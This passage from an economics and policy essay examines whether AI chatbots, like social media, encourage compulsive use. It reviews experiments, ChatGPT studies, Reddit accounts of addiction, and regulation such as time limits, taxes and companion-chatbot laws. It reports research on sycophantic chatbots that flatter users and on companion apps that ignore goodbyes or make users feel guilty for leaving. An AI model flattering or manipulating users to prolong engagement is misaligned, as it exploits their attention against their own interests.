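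The estimated financial loss is also modest. Allcott and colleagues scale down from the $2.50 payment and find that a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce people's use to the level they would choose in advance, before counting the effect of habit. The first of the 24 extra minutes is almost worth having, while the last leaves the person worse off at a rate of $1.09 an hour. The average loss is about half that rate, which comes to 22 cents a day, $4.62 over three weeks, and about $20 billion a year across American social media users. By comparison, the brief cites estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. So people can use a product much more than they want to and still be better off having it.

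Allcott and colleagues name several limitations. The experiment took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were using their phones more, although participants described similar self-control problems for 2019. Short videos have since become much more common. The participants were volunteers, and adjusting for their age, income and other characteristics raised the estimate. Their average age was 34 and none was under 18. Fewer people would probably have used the limits without the guided set-up. The model also leaves out how one person's use affects other people.

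### When people stay because others do

That effect can keep a whole group on a platform. Many people use one because their friends do, and would pay for everyone to leave. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), which found that social media benefits its users when researchers consider each user alone, but does net harm once they count the harm to non-users.

Suppose a student would be $10 better off if an app didn't exist. If she alone left it, she would miss her friends' plans and jokes, a loss she values at $40. She would need at least $30 to leave by herself, so an economist who offered her money to quit would conclude that she values the app at $30. But she would pay up to $10 for the whole school, including her, to leave.

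A test based on limits would miss this student, because she has no self-control problem. But a trap and a self-control problem can reinforce each other. When one person stays online longer than she intended, her friends have more reason to be online too, and their extra use strengthens their own habits.

Some groups have found ways to go without a product together. Parents who join Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed it, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

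Chatbots should create weaker traps of this kind, because a person can use one even if none of her friends do. A student might still feel she has to use AI for her essays because her classmates use it for theirs, but that trap would be caused by competition for grades.

### What the ChatGPT studies found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random group with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of its advanced voice mode on at least one day.

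Emotional use was concentrated in a small group even among the heaviest users. In a sample of about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never showed most signs of emotional use. The top tenth for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Of the 4,076 users who answered a survey, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. Most showed little change in how emotional their conversations were, while small groups became more emotional or less so. If emotional use were strongly habit-forming, more people should have become more emotional, unless their habits had already leveled off. That is possible because they were already heavy users, and in Becker and Murphy's model even a strong habit eventually levels off.

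The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

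The assignment clearly affected how long people talked. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. A company can therefore raise use by changing a chatbot's manner, though part of the gap between voice and text may be because spoken exchanges take longer.

The effects on dependence are harder to interpret. People assigned to either voice reported slightly less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the voices also led people to use it for longer. If longer use causes dependence, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out the dependence caused by the extra use. The advantages of voice also faded among people who talked for longer.

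People who used ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it, and socializing less. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so this is only a correlation. Phang and colleagues report that people who socialized less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, so socializing less may be partly a cause of heavier use.

The trial also had little chance of producing compulsive use. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Average use hardly changed over the four weeks, which could mean that the habit was weak or that people doing a daily task for $100 simply stopped when the task was done.

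### People who say they are addicted

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* covers people at the other extreme. Its authors analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, written up to April 2025, in which people described their own use of chatbots as addictive. They could assign 224 of these to a type:

| Type | Entries | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Living in invented stories, often with favourite characters or celebrities |
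| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treating a chatbot as a partner, close friend or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asking one question after another without being able to stop |

The "genie" in the title refers to users' ability, in all three, to get exactly what they want with very little effort. Many people said they couldn't stop thinking of new plots to try. A feed eventually shows its viewer something dull, but a person bored with a roleplay can change the story herself.

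Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant thoughts about the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut back. The failed attempts are closest to what economists call a self-control problem. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Deleting an app is a weak commitment device because reinstalling it takes a minute.

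People's accounts of recovery also differed by type. According to UBC News, some replaced the chatbot with writing, drawing or games, while people with emotional attachments found that building real relationships helped most. If these accounts are right, a time limit alone may do little for someone who has nothing to replace the chatbot with.

These accounts show that some people have serious trouble stopping, which the averages in a trial can easily hide. They can't show how common the problem is.

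### Flattery, comfort and loneliness

Experiments on flattery mostly measure its effect on judgement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, people made a decision after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or no chatbot. The conversations lasted at most four minutes, which is too short to form a habit. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment is described later in this section, cite a longer study in which sycophantic AI made talking to people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). A flattering chatbot could therefore become habit-forming by making its main alternative, talking to people, less attractive, even if people didn't come to enjoy the chatbot more.

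Chatbots also help people, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion made people less lonely. They followed some participants for a week. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot designed to change people's beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress. The study mainly compared the groups after seven days, with an exploratory follow-up at one month. The control group only answered questionnaires, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention rather than the chatbot's method. Still, people have little reason to compulsively use a product that helps them in one session.

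Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial also became slightly less lonely on average over the 28 days. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the change could be due to the season or the holidays.

The longer-term evidence is less encouraging, but it isn't experimental. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. Loneliness may also have led some people both to keep using companions and to feel worse. More hopefully, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had been able to stop using chatbots altogether.

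### Paying people to give up ChatGPT

The nearest equivalent to the social media experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them at a rate of $40 a week to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

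The people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked family members for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking the chatbot. Their working hours, emotional state and general wellbeing did not change measurably.

Two weeks after the break, the people who took it were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and said they were using AI less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The records are better evidence of a habit than self-reports, and they don't show one, though they are too imprecise to rule out a habit as strong as the one for social media. The lasting fall in loneliness may have a different cause, such as people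 continuing to see the friends they had turned to during the break.

The loneliness results have some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks. Even a real effect on loneliness wouldn't show that use is compulsive, because a person might use ChatGPT exactly as much as she plans to and not notice that she is talking to her colleagues less. Economists would call this an unforeseen cost, and telling her about it might be enough to correct it.

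### The missing test

Zhao and colleagues did not offer people optional limits or ask them to predict their future use, so their experiment can't show how much chatbot use is compulsive. No published study appears to have done this for chatbots. Repeating Allcott and colleagues' design with regular users of assistants or companions would be fairly simple. Researchers would announce payments for lower use three weeks in advance, offer limits to a separate random group, and keep recording everyone's use for at least six weeks after the payments ended.

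The theories in earlier sections predict different results:

| What users are like | Use before the payments start | Use after they end | Demand for limits | Forecasts of their own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit and no self-control problem | No change | Returns to normal at once | Little | About right |
| A habit that they take into account | Falls | Stays lower for a while | Little | About right |
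| A habit that they ignore | Little change | Stays lower for a while | Little | Right or too low |
| A habit and a self-control problem they know about | Falls | Stays lower for a while | Strong | About right |
| A habit and a self-control problem they don't know about | Falls a little | Stays lower for a while | Little | Too low |

Real users will probably be a mixture, like the social media users, who ignored their habit, wanted limits, and slightly underestimated their future use.

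Researchers could also test Bernheim and Rangel's idea that cues put people into a state in which they don't weigh downsides. If that happens with chatbots, a limit that people can override immediately should have little effect, while a short forced delay might work well because it gives the urge time to pass. Allcott and colleagues assigned different delays to different people for this kind of comparison and are analysing the results separately.

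The calculation would be the same as for social media. Suppose people use a companion app for 30 minutes a day, and limits cut this by 3 minutes. Payments cut it by 12 minutes while they last, by 3 in the next three weeks, and by 1.5 in the three weeks after that. Then ρ = 1.5/3 − 3/12 = 0.25, each minute of stock adds one minute of use, and habit accounts for a third of steady use. The total excess is 3/(1 − 1/3) = 4.5 minutes, so 15% of use would be compulsive.

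A study of chatbots would need some changes to the design. Researchers would have to record use of several assistants across each participant's devices, since a person who reaches her limit on ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini. They should also separate work from other uses, because someone who pays to block a companion chatbot at midnight may want unlimited help with a spreadsheet the next morning. And because emotional use is so concentrated, a random sample would contain few of the people most likely to have a problem, so researchers would need to deliberately recruit many heavy users of companion chatbots and report their results separately.

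## Which rules would weaken the incentive?

Nobody has yet measured how much chatbot use is compulsive, so governments have to judge rules by theory and by how similar rules affected other products. A rule can reduce what a company gains from extra use, restrict how it designs the product, help users predict their own behaviour, or change how many rivals the company has.

### Limits on time

A time limit directly reduces the gain, because a company has no reason to hold a user's attention once she reaches the limit. Ichihashi and Kim study a "digital curfew", which lowers the total attention a user can give to all services.

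If there is only one service, the right time limit removes its incentive to be addictive. In the earlier example, a monopolist whose user has one hour sets addictiveness, d, at 0.307 and leaves her a payoff of zero. Without addictive features, she would choose to spend 0.69 hours. If a regulator caps her time at 0.69 hours, the monopolist can get all of it with d = 0, and the user's payoff rises to 0.153.

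When two or more services compete, a limit on total time cannot eliminate addictive features, because each service can still take minutes from the others. But a limit can reduce them and leave the user better off. With two rival services and a user who has an hour, d is 0.163 and her payoff is 0.072. The best total limit in this example, calculated from Ichihashi and Kim's equations, is about 0.55 hours, which lowers d to 0.060 and raises her payoff to 0.113.

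A cap on each service does better. If she can spend at most half an hour on each of the two, neither can gain minutes from the other, so d falls to zero and her payoff rises to 0.287. But the cap has to be close to what she would use if the services had no addictive features. In the model, a loose cap can do harm. With a cap of 0.7 hours on each service, d rises slightly, to 0.171, and her payoff falls to 0.061. The services can still compete for her minutes, and she gains less by dropping one because the cap limits how much time she can move to the other.

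A user could also limit her own time, but companies design for millions of people and won't change a product for one. If she alone cut her time to 0.55 hours, d would stay at 0.163 and her payoff would fall from 0.072 to 0.046. If everyone did so, each person's payoff would be 0.113. Ichihashi and Kim show that in equilibrium nobody chooses to limit herself. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did set limits, presumably because the limits helped them resist temptation, a benefit that doesn't depend on what others do.

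### Curfews on games

From November 2011, South Korea's "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues (2018) found, in a national survey of adolescents, practically no lasting effect on internet use. Lee and colleagues (2017) estimated that teenagers slept only a minute or two longer. Children could get around the law by logging in with a parent's identity number or by playing on a phone, since it did not cover most mobile games. South Korea abolished the law effective January 2022.

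China's 2007 "fatigue" system, which Ichihashi and Kim mention, required games to reduce or stop rewards after a player had spent a certain number of hours on them. In 2019 the government limited minors to 90 minutes of play on ordinary days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about 7 billion hours of playing time and found no sign that the 2019 rule reduced heavy play. Accounts were about 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule than before it. The data did not identify minors, so more play by adults could have hidden a fall among minors.

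In 2021 China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and enforced it with identity checks. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time in its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. That figure counts a child who plays on a grandparent's account as an adult, so it overstates the drop. Even so, the rule probably reduced children's play much more than the Korean law did, because it covered phones, allowed far fewer hours of play and was harder to evade.

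These evaluations measured how long people played, but did not test whether companies made their games less addictive, the main benefit in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Tencent had little reason to make that change, because minors accounted for so little of the time spent on its games that redesigning a game for everyone would have cost more than it gained.

### Default limits

A default limit applies unless someone changes it. In 2023 TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, but they could continue by entering a passcode. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents made public through Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that people chose for themselves cut use by 16%.

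The difference probably comes from when people make the decision. TikTok asked teenagers whether to continue when they were most tempted, while adults in the experiment planned for the next day. Allcott and colleagues suggest that regulators could require apps to prompt people to set limits, or to impose default limits that users can adjust or turn off. They also note that most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately. A short delay before the override might work better.

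In August 2026, Meta agreed to a stricter default for teenagers when it settled a case with 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook. They include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from these users, and offer them a feed without personalized recommendations.

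A two-hour limit on Meta's apps may do little for a teenager who can then open TikTok. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. Meta has an interest in this claim because it wants its rivals to accept the same rules, but Allcott and colleagues also found that when limits freed up time, people spent much of it on other apps.

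### Norway's slot machines

People don't always find a substitute. Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed all of them a year later. Lund (2009) surveyed players before and after the removal. Afterward, they gambled less often overall and reported fewer gambling problems, and she found little sign that they had moved to other games or illegal machines.

In Italy, where spending rose in the areas that lost the most machines, players could still crowd into the remaining venues. Norway removed the machines from every venue, and its state gambling company later introduced new ones that required a player card and limited how much a person could lose.

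Norway's 2007 ban on slot machines is a weaker guide to how a chatbot ban would work, because few people could gamble on their phones then. Someone who loses access to one companion app can install another within a minute. Banning chatbots would also remove helpful products along with harmful ones, which was less of a concern with slot machines.

### Taxes and advertising bans

A corrective tax on users, like Gruber and Köszegi's cigarette tax, makes each session more expensive for the user, while a tax on attention revenue reduces what the company earns from it. In Ichihashi and Kim's basic model, the revenue tax has no effect on d, the service's addictiveness. Addictive features cost the company nothing to add, so a company that keeps 80% of its advertising revenue after tax still earns the most by capturing as much attention as possible.

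A tax matters when addictive features cost money. In the earlier arms race, each rival could spend 0.01 on a feature that took 0.03 worth of attention from the other. The feature stops being profitable only if the tax is above two thirds, because the company then keeps less than the 0.01 it spent.

Each chatbot message costs money to answer, so a smaller tax could be enough. Suppose a message brings in an average of 0.6 cents in advertising and costs 0.5 cents to answer. A 20% tax on that revenue leaves the company 0.48 cents, so it loses money on each extra message. If the cost falls to 0.1 cents, the company still makes 0.38 cents per message after the same tax, so most of the incentive remains.

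The company may also pass the tax on to advertisers. After Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added 2% to advertisers' bills for ads shown there. If advertisers keep buying at the higher price, the platform earns nearly as much from each minute of use as before.

A ban on advertising to minors, as in the proposed Youth AI Privacy Act in the United States, would eliminate advertising revenue from their use. It would change little for ChatGPT at present, because OpenAI shows ads only to adults, but it would prevent OpenAI from changing that policy later. A company could still profit from a teenager's habit through subscriptions, or through advertising once the teenager is an adult.

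YouTube provides a partial test. In January 2020, after a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, it stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children, which reduced what those videos earned. Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that creators of these videos then produced about 13% less and that views of their channels fell by about a fifth. The loss of revenue reduced use, but partly because children had fewer videos to watch, and good videos may have disappeared along with bad ones.

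### Design caps and the antitrust problem

Ichihashi and Kim show that when addictive features are expensive, companies can all earn more by capping them together. But an agreement between competitors to limit their products can break antitrust law, and American cigarette companies asked Congress for protection from it before they gave up broadcast advertising. Such agreements are risky because companies allowed to drop infinite scrolling together could also agree to stop making costly improvements that users want. A government can avoid this problem by setting the cap itself.

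The payments in the Meta settlement are meant to extend a time limit to the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reports that about 70% of the total is guaranteed, and the rest depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar limits and paying a matching share. If they do, Meta's own limit would tighten from two hours to one. According to Platformer, the time limit will last ten years if those rivals adopt it and five if they don't.

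Meta is therefore willing to pay about $5 billion more and accept a stricter limit if its competitors do the same. This fits the theory, since Meta would lose fewer minutes to them if they faced the same limit. Meta may also just want them to bear similar costs. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, point out that the deal could help Meta by binding its rivals while leaving its recommendation business largely intact.

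Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the method and found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million on terms that look similar. It will pay another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Both deals give officials who are supposed to judge what is good for the public a financial reason to spread one company's terms.

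A one-hour limit is easy to check, but it doesn't regulate what happens during the hour. New York's SAFE for Kids Act instead targets a feature, prohibiting algorithmic feeds for users under 18 unless a parent consents. Allcott and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because it doesn't restrict access. They warn that regulators must separate addictive features from merely engaging ones, and that there is little research on the difference.

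A rule on goodbyes looks practical for companion chatbots. It could forbid an app from ignoring a user's goodbye or making her feel guilty for leaving. De Freitas and colleagues have shown how to test for this behavior with simulated conversations, and Flourish shows that an app can comply. A general ban on "engagement hooks" would be much harder to enforce, since existing tests don't identify hooks reliably.

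### Foresight and rivals

Warnings and training can help people who don't foresee forming a habit. Allcott and colleagues suggest teaching people how autoplay and infinite scrolling hold their attention, and cite an experiment in which a digital wellness course reduced college students' reports of addictive behaviour. Such courses don't change what the company gains from extra use, though informed users may refuse to join a badly designed service.

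Adding rivals is riskier, because the effect depends on whether attention is scarce and whether people use several services. It may be safer to make habits less specific to one brand, for example by requiring chatbot companies to let users take their stored memories to a competitor. Each new user would then be worth less to the company that recruited her. Viard (2007) found that prices fell after a similar rule in 1993 let American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. But portable memories would make it easier to use several chatbots, which could increase business stealing if the companies earn revenue from attention.

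### What the lawsuits decided

Lawsuits can make a harmful design expensive. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, according to Scientific American (2026). The jury awarded $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies have appealed.

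The verdict covers the harm to one young woman and doesn't forbid the features. Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion.

The states' case against Meta produced new rules for Meta but no court ruling on design. The judge denied most of both sides' requests to decide the case before trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The trial began on August 18, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The judge has since approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The deal's design terms bind Meta but set no precedent for other companies. The law firm Lowenstein notes that the deal doesn't necessarily resolve claims by private plaintiffs and school districts.

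The settlement's design terms probably matter more than its money. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or at most about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. The guaranteed part doesn't reduce what Meta gains from each extra minute teenagers spend on its apps, because Meta owes it regardless of their future use. Only the prospect of new claims over future designs reduces that gain.

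Courts have decided less about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the settlements left open whether the product was defective. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Florida's suit against OpenAI extends the dispute to a general assistant, but a complaint doesn't establish that any feature of ChatGPT is defective.

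### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly required disclosures and reminders. The table lists the provisions most relevant to engagement.

| Place | Law or proposal | Provisions on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI |
| New York | AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companions must state at the start, and every three hours in long conversations, that they are not human |
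| European Union | AI Act, with a ban on manipulation in force since February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm |
| China | Rules on human-like AI, published in draft in December 2025 | Providers may not aim to create dependence or replace social contact; they must suggest a break after two hours and let users leave easily |

California and New York also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These procedures may save lives, but they don't change the incentive to prolong use.

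A reminder every three hours will reach few people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. People who talk for three hours may need help most, but a reminder they can dismiss resembles TikTok's passcode. An early version of California's bill would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and features that encourage more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

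The Chinese draft comes closest to regulating addictiveness directly. Its rule on leaving would cover the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, and it would require providers to intervene when users show signs of dependence. Providers would then have to monitor how users feel, which creates a serious privacy problem and gives providers information they could also use to keep users talking.

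The European ban covers only techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it may not apply to a chatbot that takes up twenty unwanted minutes of a user's day. The European Commission has planned a separate Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design more broadly. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media.

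### The case against intervention

Rules that reduce compulsive use can also take away use that people value. About 42% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. A strict limit would take something from these people and give them little in return. Allcott and colleagues also note that some young people use social media to find others with similar backgrounds or experiences, and say it is unclear whether adolescents are better off with no use than with unregulated use. A lonely teenager may lose a source of comfort if a law keeps her from using a chatbot. Defaults that adults can change avoid much of this loss, but they do less for people with a severe problem.

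A separate objection is that such rules may restrict free expression. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes critics who think the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. The critics' view has some basis. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on personalized feeds for minors stand, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from them by default. Meta has now accepted a similar restriction by contract. Rules on how a chatbot speaks, such as a ban on expressing sadness when a user leaves, may be more vulnerable to this objection than rules on notifications or time.

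It is also uncertain how much harm these products cause. Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher wellbeing than those who don't use it. A jury's finding that one plaintiff's injury is credible doesn't measure the average effect on other users. Governments also lack the measurements to calculate the right tax or cap for chatbots. This uncertainty is a good argument against large, permanent restrictions, but a weaker one against small restrictions that a government can test, for example by first introducing default limits for a random group of users.

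Finally, regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, but the surviving apps also faced fewer competitors.

Companion apps would be especially vulnerable to compliance costs. Appfigures estimates that the bottom 90% of them earned an average of about $30,000 each in the first half of 2025. If age checks and audits cost $100,000 a year, most of these apps would have to close, while OpenAI or Meta could easily afford it. Exempting small companies would keep the market open, but a small developer that depends on a few devoted users may have the strongest incentive to make its app hard to leave.
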